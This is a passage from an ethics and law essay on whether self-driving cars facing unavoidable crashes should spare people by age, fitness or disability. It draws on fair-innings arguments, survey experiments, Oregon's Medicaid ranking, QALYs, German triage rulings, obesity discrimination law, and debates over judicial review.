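Early deaths are a bigger problem for Daniels's general theory. Davies explains in *Ageing and terminal illness* that the planner has to assume everyone will live through every stage of life and reach the same age. Without that assumption, young people can't treat money that goes to the old as money for their own future, because some of them will die before they are old. Davies credits this objection to Hugh Lazenby. It is strong against a scheme that takes health care from the young and saves it for old age, but much weaker against a car that spares the young, because people receive the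 benefit first and those who die early never reach the age at which the rule disadvantages them.

Over a whole life, sparing the young meets the German Ethics Commission's condition of equal prior risk if we measure risk in expected years lost, because everyone's expected loss falls from 35p to 10p years. If we count deaths instead, everyone's lifetime risk of death is still equal, but it stays at p.

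At any given moment, the rule fails the condition on either measure. On the day the software goes into use, a 20-year-old's chance of dying in such a dilemma drops from a half to zero, while a 70-year-old's rises from a half to one, and both know which group they belong to. The commission wrote about "every road user", which most naturally means the people on the road today.

### Choosing behind a veil of ignorance

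The philosopher John Rawls proposed that people should choose the principles of a just society behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing who they would be in it. In *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good*, Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019) tested whether reasoning this way changes people's moral judgements. In one experiment, a self-driving car could save nine pedestrians by swerving into a wall and killing its passenger. Some of the 735 participants first imagined that they had an equal chance of being any of the ten people. They then approved of saving the nine more often than participants who had imagined a nine-in-ten chance of being the passenger. Since both groups had thought about probabilities, Huang and colleagues concluded that impartiality made the difference.

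That experiment was about numbers of people, but the researchers and others later ran two experiments on age. During the Covid pandemic, they asked Americans about a hospital with one ventilator left. A 65-year-old had arrived first, and staff were already preparing to use the machine when a 25-year-old came in. Either patient would live to 80 if saved. Participants read that some ethicists favour "first come, first served" because it doesn't discriminate by age, and that utilitarians would save the most years of life. They said whether it was morally acceptable to give the ventilator to the younger patient.

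Half of the participants answered that question directly. The others first imagined having a 50 per cent chance of being each patient and said what they would want the doctor to do, purely for their own sake.

| | First experiment (414 people) | Second experiment (1,256 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted the younger patient saved when they might be either | 73.2% | 77.4% |
| Found saving the younger patient acceptable, after the exercise | 65.8% | 61.2% |
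| Found it acceptable, without the exercise | 53.2% | 53.0% |

The exercise had the largest effect on older people. In the second experiment, 62 per cent of participants aged 60 or over who had done the exercise found it acceptable to save the younger patient, compared with 33 per cent of those who had not. The researchers found no remaining difference between age groups among participants who had done the exercise, and took this as evidence that self-interest had influenced the older participants' answers.

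The figures above exclude more than a quarter of the original participants, who failed a comprehension check. With them included, the exercise still raised support by eight or nine points. The finding about older people is less certain because only 110 participants were 60 or over, and the 62 per cent figure has a margin of error of about 15 points.

The exercise also favors the young almost by arithmetic alone. Someone with an even chance of being either patient can expect 27.5 more years if the doctor saves the younger one and 7.5 if the doctor saves the older one. This is another form of the two-dilemma calculation, and it also assumes that what matters is how many years people can expect to get. A 65-year-old who knows which patient he is may reply that he never agreed to the gamble. People can also find a choice acceptable without thinking that a doctor, let alone a car, has to make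 it.

People who discussed the reasons for favouring the young took a different view. In *Should age matter in COVID-19 triage?*, Kuylen, Kim and colleagues (2021) held four two-hour online workshops over three weeks with 22 people from south-east London. The participants heard presentations on fair innings and other principles, discussed them and worked through cases. They rejected fair innings both at the start and at the end. They preferred saving the most lives to saving the most years, and most agreed that "a life is a life". Some objected that many people only begin their own projects in retirement.

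Twenty-two Londoners are too few to show what the public thinks. About a third of the recruits were 65 or over, and it may be awkward to tell a pensioner in the same discussion that she has had her share of life. But the group had far more time and information than anyone who answered the surveys about cars. Some kinds of reflection therefore support the preference for the young more than others. It gained support when people imagined being either patient, but hours of discussion didn't persuade this group.

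### Equal worth at every age

The chapter in which Harris set out the fair innings argument also contains a strong argument against using age at all. All of us who want to go on living have "the rest of our lives" to lose, and hardly any of us know how long that will be. A man of 70 may value what he has left as much as a woman of 20 values hers. If they want to live equally strongly, killing either is equally unjust.

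Harris illustrated this with a fire in a lecture theatre full of students aged 17 to 55. If rescuers could save only some of them, it would seem invidious to shout "youngest first!" He also imagined an accident in which rescuers pass over a man with terminal cancer because he has only six months to live, so that his first misfortune becomes the reason for a second.

In 1985 Harris thought that the fair innings argument might decide between people who are clearly old and people who clearly aren't. According to Holm (2024), in *The Contested Value of Life*, Harris later rejected the argument completely and held that age should never count.

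The strict version is hard to accept in extreme cases. Harris himself admitted that most people would treat a patient who would live for ten years afterwards rather than one who would live for six months. Persad and colleagues similarly object to drawing lots between someone who could gain 40 years and someone who could gain four months. These examples show that the amount of life left can matter, but they are weaker support for using age, because a healthy woman of 70 usually has many years ahead of her.

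The Oxford geriatrician Grimley Evans (1997), in *The rationing debate*, attacked the surveys that appeared to support rationing by age. Their questions typically described two patients of different ages and a treatment for only one of them, and rarely offered a coin toss as an answer. The surveys also had no control question in which the patients differed in skin colour. If such a question had revealed racial prejudice, nobody would have based health policy on the answers. Bigman and Gray (2020) made very similar points about the Moral Machine.

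Grimley Evans also argued that only the person living a life can say what it is worth, so officials should not add up other people's years. And if years matter because of the happiness they contain, a fair innings should depend on how happy someone has been. The deprived would then take priority over the rich and fortunate. Men might also take priority over women, because women live longer. Williams would accept part of this, since he wanted to count the quality of life as well as its length, but few people would let a car choose whom to spare on that basis.

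### The insult to old people

Old people might also object to what such a rule implies about them. An old man would know, each time he crossed the road, that every approaching car was programmed to hit him rather than anyone younger if it could not avoid both. Grimley Evans warned against using age to create a class of people whose lives society considers not worth its money.

Persad and colleagues reply that everyone who is 65 now was once 25. In their view, treating older people worse because of a stereotype is ageist, but treating them differently because they have already had more years is not. This is a good answer to the complaint that old people never benefit from the rule, but a less complete answer to the complaint that it insults them.

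If a town made everyone over 70 use the back entrance of its restaurants, everybody would get the same treatment over a lifetime, but the town would still be humiliating its older residents. In a doctoral thesis on justice between generations, Bidadanure argues that comparing whole lives cannot explain why some inequalities between age groups are unjust. McKerlie describes theories that apply fairness between stages of life as well as between complete lives.

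Much of the disagreement about age depends on whether people compare whole lives or stages of life. Someone who compares only whole lives will think a car that spares the young is fair to everyone except the first generation. Someone who also compares people at the same moment will see that a pensioner has a worse chance than the student beside him. Sparing the young is easier to defend than the back entrance, because it preserves years of life and the back entrance achieves nothing. But its supporters may have mixed motives. Grimley Evans reports that in British surveys many people regarded older people as having lower social worth, and a programmer can't tell by counting answers how many came from that attitude.

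### Drawing a line between 30 and 40

Harris illustrated a further difficulty with the fair innings argument using two dialysis patients aged 30 and 40. Neither has reached the threshold of 70, so they have equal claims under the argument. But the 30-year-old can object that 40 years is already a much fairer innings than 30. A 20-year-old could make the same objection to the 30-year-old. If each younger patient did so, the threshold would fall towards zero and the youngest person would always come first.

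Harris considered a reply that compares living to running a mile. If most people need seven minutes to finish, a runner who gets four minutes has no fairer a chance of finishing than one who gets three. Similarly, 40 years may be no closer to a complete life than 30. He thought this had some force, but pointed out that people also value the distance they cover, even if they don't finish. His compromise was to let age decide only when no reasonable person would doubt that one candidate was nearing old age and the other was not, and to choose arbitrarily in all other cases.

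A doctor might manage with that, but a programmer has to turn it into numbers. Suppose the car spares the younger person only if it estimates that one person is over 70 and the other under 50. A woman of 71 would face certain death where a woman of 69 would have an even chance. Because the car estimates ages from images, an error of two or three years could change who dies.

A weighted lottery would make the difference less abrupt. The complete lives system already works with chances of treatment, and a car could likewise give the 20-year-old an 80 per cent chance of survival and the 70-year-old 20 per cent, with the odds shifting gradually for ages in between. In the two-dilemma example, each person's expected loss would be (0.2 × 60p) + (0.8 × 10p) = 20p, still well below the 35p of an even coin toss. People who were already old when the lottery began would have an expected loss of 8p instead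 of 10p. The car would still distinguish by age, but nobody would be certain to die because of their age.

### Age in anti-discrimination law

The law often permits distinctions by age that it would forbid by race. Under Britain's Equality Act 2010, someone who directly discriminates by age can defend it as a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. There is no such general defence for direct discrimination by race. The EU's employment directive of 2000 also lets member states allow differences in treatment by age if they have a legitimate aim and the means are appropriate and necessary.

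American constitutional law is more lenient still. In *Massachusetts Board of Retirement v. Murgia* (1976), the Supreme Court upheld a law that made state police officers retire at 50. The Court applied the same undemanding test it used for most laws that disadvantage the poor. One of its reasons was that old age is "a stage that each of us will reach" if we live a normal span. Daniels made a similar argument seven years later.

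The rules are less settled in medicine, the closest comparison to a crash. Persad and colleagues note that hospitals have given dialysis and scarce organs to younger patients first. Britain's National Health Service once implicitly refused dialysis to people over 65, according to Daniels. During the Covid pandemic, the civil rights office of the US health department issued a statement on rationing. Bioethics Today's *Cherishing our Elderly and COVID Rationing* says that a strict reading of the statement would forbid favouring the younger patient, although several hospitals' policies did so. British guidelines on Covid treatment allowed doctors to consider a patient's chance of survival but not life expectancy, which Kuylen and colleagues attribute to concern about indirect age discrimination.

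Rule 9 makes no exceptions for age, even when the choice is between a child and a 90-year-old. Age comes first in its list of forbidden grounds, although the German constitution's list, which includes sex, race and faith, leaves it out. The commission therefore went further than the constitution's wording required. The EU's ban also covers age.

There are good reasons to be stricter with cars than with employers. An employer knows a worker's date of birth, while a car would have to estimate a person's age. A worker who loses a job because of age can challenge the decision in court, but someone killed by a car's decision cannot. Most legal age limits also set when people may start or must stop doing something, and do not determine who lives or dies.

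The two-dilemma calculation gives a rough estimate of how much life expectancy is lost to this strictness. If a car ignores age and is equally likely to hit either person, everyone who lives a normal span loses an expected 25p more years than if the car spares the young. If p were 1 in 100,000, that would be a little over two hours per person.

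## Fitness, body weight and disability

The strongest argument for sparing the young is that they have far more years left to live. An athlete will usually live only a few years longer than a heavier person of the same age, so a preference for sparing athletes needs some other justification.

The Moral Machine's results don't show what that justification might be. The published effect of fitness combines choices about large people with choices about athletes, so it could come from admiration for athletes, dislike of large people or both. Visitors may have thought athletes were more likely to survive or would live longer. They may have held large people responsible for their weight, or simply thought less of them.

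### Survival, life expectancy, responsibility and stigma

Everyone the car hit in the dilemmas was certain to die, so respondents who took them literally can't have chosen based on who was more likely to survive being hit. On a real road, a car that minimizes deaths would usually spare the less fit person, as it would a frail pedestrian, because both are more likely to die if hit.

Body weight seems to affect a driver's risk of dying in a crash. In 2013, Thomas Rice and Motao Zhu compared American drivers who had collided with each other and found that severely obese drivers were about 80 per cent more likely to die than drivers of normal weight. Pedestrians have no seat belt or steering wheel, so the figure may not apply to them. If heavier pedestrians were also more likely to die when hit, that would be an argument for sparing the large man.

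Life expectancy is a better reason, but a weak one. In 2009 the Prospective Studies Collaboration, which pooled data on about 900,000 people, found that moderate obesity shortened life by two to four years and severe obesity by eight to ten. A man who is 1.80 metres tall counts as moderately obese from about 97 kilograms and severely obese from about 130. Many professional rugby players weigh more than 97 kilograms, and a drawing of a large man doesn't show whether he has reached either weight.

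A programmer who relied on a gap of two to four years in life expectancy would also have to use larger gaps. Women outlive men by about five years in the United States. Raj Chetty and colleagues found in 2016 that the richest 1 per cent of American men lived almost 15 years longer than the poorest 1 per cent. Software that spared athletes because they live longer should therefore also spare women before men, and the executive before the homeless man.

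A picture doesn't show why someone is heavy, either. Twin studies commonly attribute between 40 and 70 per cent of the variation in body weight to genes, and some medicines for depression or psychosis cause weight gain. Nobody suggests that a car should hit skiers first because they chose a dangerous sport. Similarly, a man who is large only because he eats too much is responsible for his weight, but not for the car's failed brakes.

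Stigma is the only one of the four reasons that needs no further facts about the person in the picture, and it is also common. Tessa Charlesworth and Mahzarin Banaji studied millions of results from an online test of automatic associations and found that bias about sexual orientation fell by about a third between 2007 and 2016, while bias about body weight did not. This doesn't prove that stigma explains the Moral Machine's results. Some visitors may have used fitness only because they had to choose somehow, and the most common position of the fitness slider was equality.

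People also seem to think it wrong to give disabled patients lower priority, even for a respectable reason. *The Moral Justifications of Disability Discrimination in Health Care Allocation* describes an experiment in which a hospital did this to a disabled patient. Different groups of participants read that he would not live as long, that treatment would work less well, that his quality of life was lower, that he was less productive, or that he would cost more. On a scale where 7 was the most wrong, average ratings ranged from 5.52 to 5.81, and were 5.81 when the hospital gave no reason. The experiment did not ask about body weight.

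### Oregon's telephone survey

In the early 1990s Oregon used survey answers about illness and disability to rank medical treatments, until the federal government decided that this conflicted with an anti-discrimination law. *The "Oregon Plan" and the ADA* (Roggin, 1994) traces the plan to 1987, when the state stopped paying for some transplants under Medicaid, the public insurance programme for poor Americans. The transplants had cost $1.1 million a year for about 11 people, and the state spent the money instead on prenatal care for more than 1,500 women. That December it refused to pay for a bone-marrow transplant for Coby Howard, a seven-year-old with leukaemia. He died after a fundraising campaign had collected $80,000 of the $100,000 he needed. Doctors thought him a poor candidate for the transplant because his leukaemia was not in remission.

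The legislature then decided to insure almost everyone below the poverty line and to pay for this by covering fewer treatments. A commission of five doctors, four consumers, a nurse and a social worker would rank the treatments, and the legislature would fund as many as it could, starting from the top.

In early 1990, interviewers from Oregon State University telephoned a random sample of residents to find out how much they minded various conditions, and completed 1,001 interviews. Respondents rated 6 limitations and 23 symptoms from 0 (as bad as death) to 100 (good health), imagining each as permanent. The commission converted the average ratings into amounts to subtract from 1, the score for perfect health. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment examined the survey results in *Oregon's Survey of Public Health-State Preferences* (1992).

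| Condition | Amount subtracted |
|---|---|
| Being in bed or in a wheelchair that someone else controls | 0.560 |
| Using a walker or wheelchair under one's own control | 0.373 |
| Losing consciousness from seizures, blackouts or coma | 0.114 |
| Wearing glasses or contact lenses | 0.055 |

Oddly, losing consciousness was given only a fifth as much weight as needing someone to push a wheelchair, probably because of the order of the questions. Interviewers first described a person who had several problems at once, including blackouts and the wheelchair, and then dropped one problem at a time until only the wheelchair was left. The weight for each dropped problem was only the difference that dropping it made, while the weight for the wheelchair was the whole remaining distance from the best state of health.

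The list also included body weight, in the same question as acne. Respondents whose answers were logically consistent subtracted 0.232 for being overweight or having acne on their face, the same as for ear pain or trouble hearing. But 38 per cent of respondents contradicted themselves at least once, for example by rating a symptom as better than the best possible state of health. The commission kept their answers to keep the sample representative.

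### From ratings to a ranking

The commission sorted 709 pairs of a condition and a treatment into 17 categories, and its members ranked the categories after public hearings and 47 community meetings. They ranked treatments that prevent death and lead to full recovery first, maternity care second, and treatments that prevent death without full recovery third. Disability therefore affected the order before the commission used the survey.

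Within each category, the commission ranked treatments by their net benefit:

net benefit = expected score with treatment − expected score without it

Panels of doctors estimated how likely each outcome was, and the score for each outcome came from the survey. Suppose an illness kills everyone who goes untreated, and treatment cures 80 per cent of patients and leaves the other 20 per cent using a wheelchair. A cure scores 1 and using a wheelchair scores 1 − 0.373 = 0.627, so the net benefit is (0.8 × 1) + (0.2 × 0.627) = 0.925. If every survivor needed a wheelchair, the net benefit would fall to 0.627, although the treatment would save just as many lives.

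The commissioners then moved whatever seemed out of place, shifting 40 per cent of the pairs by at least 50 places. Before these adjustments, treatment for thumb-sucking had ranked above treatment for AIDS. In June 1991 the legislature agreed to fund the first 587 pairs.

### The federal refusal

Oregon needed federal permission to change Medicaid in this way. Louis Sullivan, the health secretary, refused it on 3 August 1992, eight days after most of the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) took effect. In its published analysis, HHS (1992), the department found considerable evidence that the list rested on the premise that a disabled person's life is worth less than another person's. The department wrote that the survey "quantifies stereotypic assumptions about persons with disabilities", because people without a disability consistently underestimate the quality of life of people who have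 it. Oregon's own commission had noticed that people who had experienced a problem considered it less severe than others did.

Oregon replied that the survey had influenced the list only slightly. The department disputed this, citing a test that replaced every survey score with 0.5. More than 120 treatments would have moved at least 30 places, and one would have moved 161. The department also objected to the commissioners' own adjustments because these had favoured treatments that restore "ability to function".

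One of the department's examples concerned responsibility for one's health. Oregon would have paid for liver transplants for most patients with cirrhosis, but not for those whose cirrhosis came from alcohol. The department saw no medical reason for the distinction and held that the state could not exclude people simply for being alcoholics, though it could require evidence that a patient had enough support to stay in rehabilitation. The state could therefore consider a patient's drinking if it affected whether the new liver would last, but could not withhold a transplant as punishment.

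### Whether the department misread the survey

Interviewers asked Oregonians how bad a condition would be for them personally and never asked whom to save. Their answers were therefore personal preferences in Dworkin's sense, unlike responses to the Moral Machine. The commission used the Oregon answers to estimate how much a treatment would help, not to decide how much the patient was worth.

Giving wheelchair use a low score does not always disadvantage wheelchair users. The table shows the net benefit of three treatments using the survey's score of 0.627, a score of 0.9 that wheelchair users might give, and the department's constant.

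| Treatment | Survey | Wheelchair users (assumed) | Constant of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saves a life and leaves the patient healthy | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Saves a life and leaves the patient using a wheelchair | 0.63 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Enables a wheelchair user to walk | 0.37 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

If respondents exaggerate how bad it is to use a wheelchair, the list gives too low a priority to saving the lives of people who will need one, and too high a priority to treatments that help people walk again. The constant gives a wheelchair user an even worse score than the survey does. The department's test therefore showed that the survey had influenced the list, but not that it had lowered disabled people's priority.

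According to Roggin, the law professor Alexander Capron similarly objected that a constant implies that all outcomes short of full health are equally good, which nobody, disabled or not, believes. Capron accepted that the ADA might forbid a state from denying care to a group because of its disability, but he thought it absurd to read the act as forbidding a state from treating other conditions first.

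The department also counted places on the list rather than treatments that lost funding. The Office of Technology Assessment found that net benefit had little effect on the final order. When it corrected the survey's inconsistent answers, 49 pairs moved by ten or more places, but none crossed the funding line.

Still, the department was right about life-saving treatment. A patient who will need a wheelchair has as much to lose by dying as anyone else, but Oregon counted that loss as smaller because of how strangers imagined life in a wheelchair. The state's lawyers did not dispute that the survey answers were biased or that this bias had affected the ranking.

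### The revised list

In November 1992 Oregon submitted a new list that did not use the survey. The commission now ranked treatments by whether they prevented death, then by whether they returned patients to a symptom-free state, and then by cost. It put all liver transplants for cirrhosis on one line and excluded only patients who kept up the habits that had destroyed their first liver.

The Bush administration left office without deciding on the plan, and the Clinton administration approved it on 19 March 1993, subject to 29 conditions. NASHP's *Breakthrough or Barrier?* links the further changes to an opinion the Justice Department had issued in January. The first condition made Oregon stop ranking treatments by whether they left patients without symptoms, because some disabled people will always have symptoms.

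The commission was left with a very crude starting order, which ranked treatments by their ability to prevent death, then by cost, and then alphabetically. An expensive treatment for severe pain would start below a cheap one for a trivial complaint if neither saved lives. The commissioners could still correct such results by hand, and the conditions allowed them to consider medical effectiveness when they did. Much of the ranking therefore depended on their judgement again.

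### How a quality-adjusted life year can disfavour disabled patients

Health economists use scores like Oregon's to calculate quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). A year in a health state with a score of 0.5 counts as half a QALY. Suppose two patients have the same fatal illness, and a $1 million treatment would give each of them ten more years. One patient is otherwise healthy and the other uses a wheelchair.

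Healthy patient: 10 × 1 = 10 QALYs, or $100,000 per QALY

Wheelchair user: 10 × 0.627 = 6.27 QALYs, or about $159,000 per QALY

An insurer that pays up to $150,000 per QALY would cover only the first patient. In practice, insurers usually assess a treatment for a whole group of patients, so people whose illness is itself disabling are the most likely to be denied coverage.

*Disability, discrimination and death* defends the method by pointing out that choosing a patient who will be able to walk implies only that being able to walk is generally better for a person, not that life in a wheelchair isn't worth living. It also discusses the "disability paradox", the finding that disabled people often report being much happier than others expect.

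More accurate scores would reduce the problem. If wheelchair users' own score were 0.9, the second patient would gain 9 QALYs at about $111,000 each, and the insurer would pay. But any score below 1 still makes ten years of that patient's life count for less than ten years of someone else's. To avoid this, an insurer could count each extra year of life as a full year for every patient, and use quality scores only to compare treatments that make people feel or function better.

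A car that maximized QALYs with Oregon's scores would also discriminate by weight. A large man or a man with acne, each with 40 years to live, would count for about 31 QALYs (40 × 0.768), compared with 40 for an athlete with the same life expectancy.

### American rules since Oregon

The Affordable Care Act of 2010 restricted such scores further in the United States. It forbids Medicare to use cost-effectiveness methods that discriminate against disabled people in coverage decisions, according to *A guide to extending and implementing generalized risk-adjusted cost-effectiveness (GRACE)*. The National Council on Disability, a federal agency, has called for a moratorium on QALYs in Medicare and Medicaid, according to *Moving to Personalized Medicine Requires Personalized Health Plans*.

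The same issue arose in hospitals during the pandemic, when Washington state recommended only palliative care for patients who had lost "reserves in energy, physical ability, cognition and general health". *COVID-19 and Biomedical Experts* describes how disability groups protested and how the federal health department's civil rights office responded that hospitals should not deny care because of stereotypes or judgements about a disabled person's worth. In May 2024 the department issued a regulation that bars organizations it funds from denying or limiting a service by using a measure that discounts the value of extending life because of disability.

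In Oregon, the dispute over quality-of-life scores continued for three decades after the 1993 approval. Terdal (2024) sent legislators Sullivan's 1992 refusal as evidence in *Support for SB1508, banning Quality Adjusted Life Years in the Prioritized List*. The Oregon Legislature's *Enrolled Senate Bill 1508* bars the state's health authority from considering general quality-of-life measures when it limits access to services, even through a source that relies on them.

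In 2026 Oregon's list had 641 lines, and the state funded 470 of them. Wilson (2026), in *Notice of Intent*, explains that the federal government requires Oregon to stop using the list to define coverage by 1 January 2027. Under the state's draft plan, officials will then use the list as a guide when deciding whether a treatment is medically necessary. The state expects to cover some additional services and to pay its health plans about 0.7 per cent more.

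### The German triage rulings

German lawmakers tried a narrower criterion, the chance of surviving the current illness. During the Covid pandemic, people with severe disabilities complained to the Federal Constitutional Court that doctors might pass them over if intensive-care beds ran out. The Basic Law says that no one may be disadvantaged because of disability. In December 2021 the court held that this required parliament to take active steps to protect disabled people. It accepted that doctors could consider a patient's chance of surviving the current illness.

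Parliament responded in December 2022 with section 5c of the Infection Protection Act. According to the Library of Congress' *Germany* (2025), doctors could allocate scarce intensive care only by patients' current and short-term probability of survival, and had to disregard disability, age and frailty as such. Two experienced doctors normally had to agree. Doctors could not take a bed from one patient to give it to another with a better chance of survival. The rule applied only if an infectious disease had contributed to the shortage.

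Suppose two patients each have a 60 per cent chance of surviving pneumonia if they get the last bed. The first has a muscle disease and would live another 8 years, and the second would live another 30. A hospital that maximized years of life would choose the second patient, but the two had equal priority under section 5c. If the muscle disease lowered the first patient's chance of surviving the pneumonia to 40 per cent, the second would get the bed. The rule prevented direct discrimination but could still disadvantage disabled people indirectly.

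The same would be true of obesity. A doctor could not refuse a large man a bed because of his weight, but could consider a serious related illness if it made him much less likely to survive the infection. The doctor would have examined him first, whereas a self-driving car would detect only his outline.

Doctors challenged the rule, and the Federal Constitutional Court declared it void in an order dated 23 September 2025 and published on 4 November. According to the operative text in the official gazette, the Bundesgesetzblatt (*Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts*, 2025), section 5c is incompatible with Article 12(1) of the Basic Law, which protects occupational freedom. The rule interfered with doctors' freedom to decide on treatment, and only a valid law can justify such interference. This law was invalid because the power to regulate triage belongs to Germany's 16 states, not the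 federal parliament. Two of the eight judges dissented.

The court therefore did not decide whether short-term survival is a fair criterion or whether protecting disabled patients restricts doctors too much. It rejected a separate complaint about freedom of conscience because the doctors had not described specific treatment decisions.

The ruling voids section 5c retroactively, but the duty from 2021 remains. Each state could pass a similar rule, and the court also discussed whether the federal parliament could protect patients through the law on treatment contracts. Two days after the court published its order, the federal and state disability commissioners called on the states to agree on uniform rules immediately (*Triage-Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts*, 2025).

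The ruling doesn't threaten the ban on weighing people against each other in car crashes, because the Basic Law expressly gives the federal parliament power over road traffic. The EU's ban applies in any case.

### When the law protects body weight

Rule 9 and the EU's ban both cover body weight. Outside road traffic, a large person often has much less protection and may have to prove that their weight amounts to a disability.

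The EU's Court of Justice considered obesity discrimination in 2014, in the case of Karsten Kaltoft, a Danish childminder who weighed about 160 kilograms and had lost his job. The court held that EU employment law does not generally ban discrimination because of obesity. Obesity can count as a disability, but only if it causes a long-term limitation, such as reduced mobility, that hinders a person's full participation in working life. A Danish court later found that Kaltoft was not disabled in this sense.

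American federal courts have often been stricter. In *Richardson v. Chicago Transit Authority* (2019), an appeals court held that even extreme obesity is an impairment under the ADA only if an underlying physiological disorder causes it. The act also protects people whom others wrongly regard as impaired, but the court required evidence that the employer had believed there was such a disorder, so a judgment based on appearance alone would not be enough. But in the same year, Washington state's supreme court held that obesity always counts as an impairment under state law.

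A few places ban weight discrimination directly, so claimants don't have to prove a disability. Michigan has banned it in employment since the 1970s, and New York City added weight and height to its human rights law in 2023. French law forbids discrimination based on physical appearance.

| Law | When it protects a large person |
|---|---|
| EU employment law | If obesity causes a long-term limitation at work |
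| ADA, as interpreted in *Richardson* | If an underlying disorder causes the obesity, or the employer believes one does |
| Washington state law | Obesity always counts as an impairment |
| Michigan and New York City law | Weight itself is a protected characteristic |
| EU rule on automated cars | Always, when the car cannot avoid risking one life or another |

A rule based on disability would work badly on the road because a car could not tell from a picture whether a large man was disabled. A large man who walks easily and does his job without difficulty might not count as disabled, so a program could value his life less without breaking the rule. The rule would still protect a man whose weight made it hard to walk.

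## When a right should override a majority

EU law protects large pedestrians from cars programmed to treat their lives as less valuable, whatever the public thinks. But in a democracy, lawmakers who forbid something most people seem to want should be able to explain why. Legal scholars have argued for decades about when a right is a good enough reason, mostly in disputes over whether judges may strike down an elected parliament's laws.

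### Why the public's view matters

Everyone on the road shares the risks that a car's software distributes, but hardly anyone has a say in who writes it. If a few experts choose the rules, everyone else has to live with a moral view they may reject. Bonnefon, one of the Moral Machine researchers, made this complaint about the German Ethics Commission. Paulo and colleagues quote him as saying that there is nothing wrong with trusting well-informed specialists, but it was unfortunate that citizens could not voice their preferences, especially where the specialists disagreed.

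The other reason is practical. Awad and colleagues wrote that even if ethicists agreed on how cars should behave, their work "would be useless if citizens were to disagree with their solution" and refused to give up conventional cars. Suppose a country has 3,000 road deaths a year, and self-driving cars would halve that number if everybody used them. Every 1 per cent of drivers who refuse to switch then means 15 more deaths a year. A choice between a child and a pensioner may not come up once in that time, and when it does, one person dies under either rule. If a ban on favouring children put off even a few drivers, their refusal to switch would matter far more than how the cars chose in dilemmas.

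Nobody has shown that the ban puts people off self-driving cars. The cars that people rated poorly when asked to consider buying one were cars that might sacrifice their own passengers, so those ratings tell us little about demand for cars that don't rank pedestrians. Allowing cars to rank people could also cause a backlash, since people in one experiment were angriest at cars that deliberately killed members of a particular group. And because a legal ban applies to every manufacturer, a customer who dislikes it can't switch to a competitor's self-driving car. To avoid the ban, he would have to keep driving himself because of a crash that he will almost certainly never see.

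The two reasons also call for different surveys. To predict sales, researchers should ask likely buyers, and Awad and colleagues say their visitors resemble the tech-savvy people who will probably buy the cars first. A survey meant to make a rule legitimate would have to ask everyone the cars could hit, including people who will never be able to afford one.

### Waldron's case for voting on rights

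Waldron (2006) argues in *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review* that people who take rights seriously still disagree about what rights there are, so it is too hasty to say that nobody may vote on other people's rights. They disagree about abortion, hate speech and affirmative action, for example, and nobody can prove their view to everyone else's satisfaction. Society still has to act, and Waldron thinks the fair way to decide is a vote in an elected legislature, which gives citizens an equal say through their representatives.

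Letting judges decide doesn't remove the disagreement. Judges disagree about rights too and also settle it by voting, sometimes five to four, but there are only a few of them and nobody elected them to represent anyone. Waldron adds that legislatures can protect unpopular people without help from a court. In the 1960s the British Parliament liberalized abortion, legalized sex between men and abolished the death penalty for murder, after debates he considers serious and responsible.

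In the dispute about age, both sides can appeal to rights. Human dignity is inviolable under the German constitution, but the text doesn't specify whether a car that spares a child instead of a pensioner violates the pensioner's dignity. A lawyer may argue that the pensioner's right to equal treatment overrides the majority's wishes. A supporter of fair innings can reply that the child has a right to a fair share of life. Calling something a right therefore doesn't show which side should win.

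Waldron also denies that people suffer tyranny whenever they lose a vote, because the people who are outvoted may not be the people whose rights are at stake. If a 25-year-old votes against cars that spare the young and loses, she has lost no rights, because the rule protects her. Majority rule is most dangerous when those who lose the vote also bear the burden. Paulo and colleagues imagine a population that is 70 per cent elderly and votes for cars to save the elderly. The Moral Machine was nearly the reverse, since most of its visitors were in their twenties and thirties and they favoured the young. However, most of Bigman and Gray's older recruits also saved the children when they had to choose, so self-interest can't be the whole explanation.

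Dworkin's deeper objection to Waldron's view was that a majority decision binds someone only if the other voters already treat that person with equal concern and respect. If terrorists vote on what to do with a hostage, the result doesn't bind the hostage, even if they let the hostage vote too. Waldron accepts the principle but thinks it can't require voters to be right about each other's rights, because no society would satisfy it. He thinks it is enough that they take those rights seriously and try in good faith to work out what they are. This standard can allow for people who would spare a child because she has had less of life, but it rules out those who would spare an executive because they think a homeless man doesn't matter.

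Others defend judicial review without claiming that judges understand rights better than politicians do. Fallon (2008), in *The Core of an Uneasy Case for Judicial Review*, would let both courts and legislatures veto a law that might reasonably be thought to violate a fundamental right. Suppose each misses 30% of these violations, and their mistakes are independent. A legislature alone would let through 30 violations in 100, but only 9 would get past both. But two vetoes also block more harmless laws than one.

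The loss from blocking a law depends on what the law would have achieved. Blocking a law that spares executives causes no extra deaths, because one of the two men dies either way, but blocking one that spares the young loses years of life, even if the loss averages only a couple of hours per person. Fallon's argument therefore supports a strict rule on status more strongly than a strict rule on age.

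### Groups that prejudice shuts out of politics

Waldron himself allows an exception, which goes back to a footnote in a 1938 case, *United States v. Carolene Products*. In it, Justice Stone of the US Supreme Court suggested that judges might need to look more closely at laws that burden "discrete and insular minorities", because prejudice against such groups can stop the political process from protecting them. Other minorities lose votes too, but farmers who lose on one issue, for example, may win on the next by making a deal with another party. A group can't do this if nobody wants it as an ally.

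John Hart Ely's test for laws that come from hostility builds on that idea. Ely thought that courts should act more like referees than moral philosophers, stepping in when one side has stopped the other from playing.

Of the three groups, homeless people are the most shut out of politics. They are few, have little money for campaigns, and often find it hard to register to vote without an address. Old people are the least shut out, because they vote in large numbers and many politicians are old. Large people are harder to rank. About two in five American adults are obese, but they seldom organize politically, and many share others' low opinion of their weight.

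Children can't vote, although this is because of their immaturity and not anybody's hostility. When voters choose whether to favour children or pensioners, children therefore depend entirely on other people's goodwill. Ely's argument thus gives pensioners little claim to special protection against a rule that favours children.

In the 1980s, American courts had to decide what officials may do in response to other people's prejudice. Linda and Anthony Sidoti, a white couple, divorced in Florida in 1980, and Linda got custody of their three-year-old daughter. The next year Anthony asked for custody because Linda was living with a Black man, Clarence Palmore, whom she soon married. The Florida judge found nothing wrong with either home and held that Anthony's resentment was not a good enough reason to move the child. But he gave Anthony custody because he expected other people to make her suffer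 for living in a mixed-race household.

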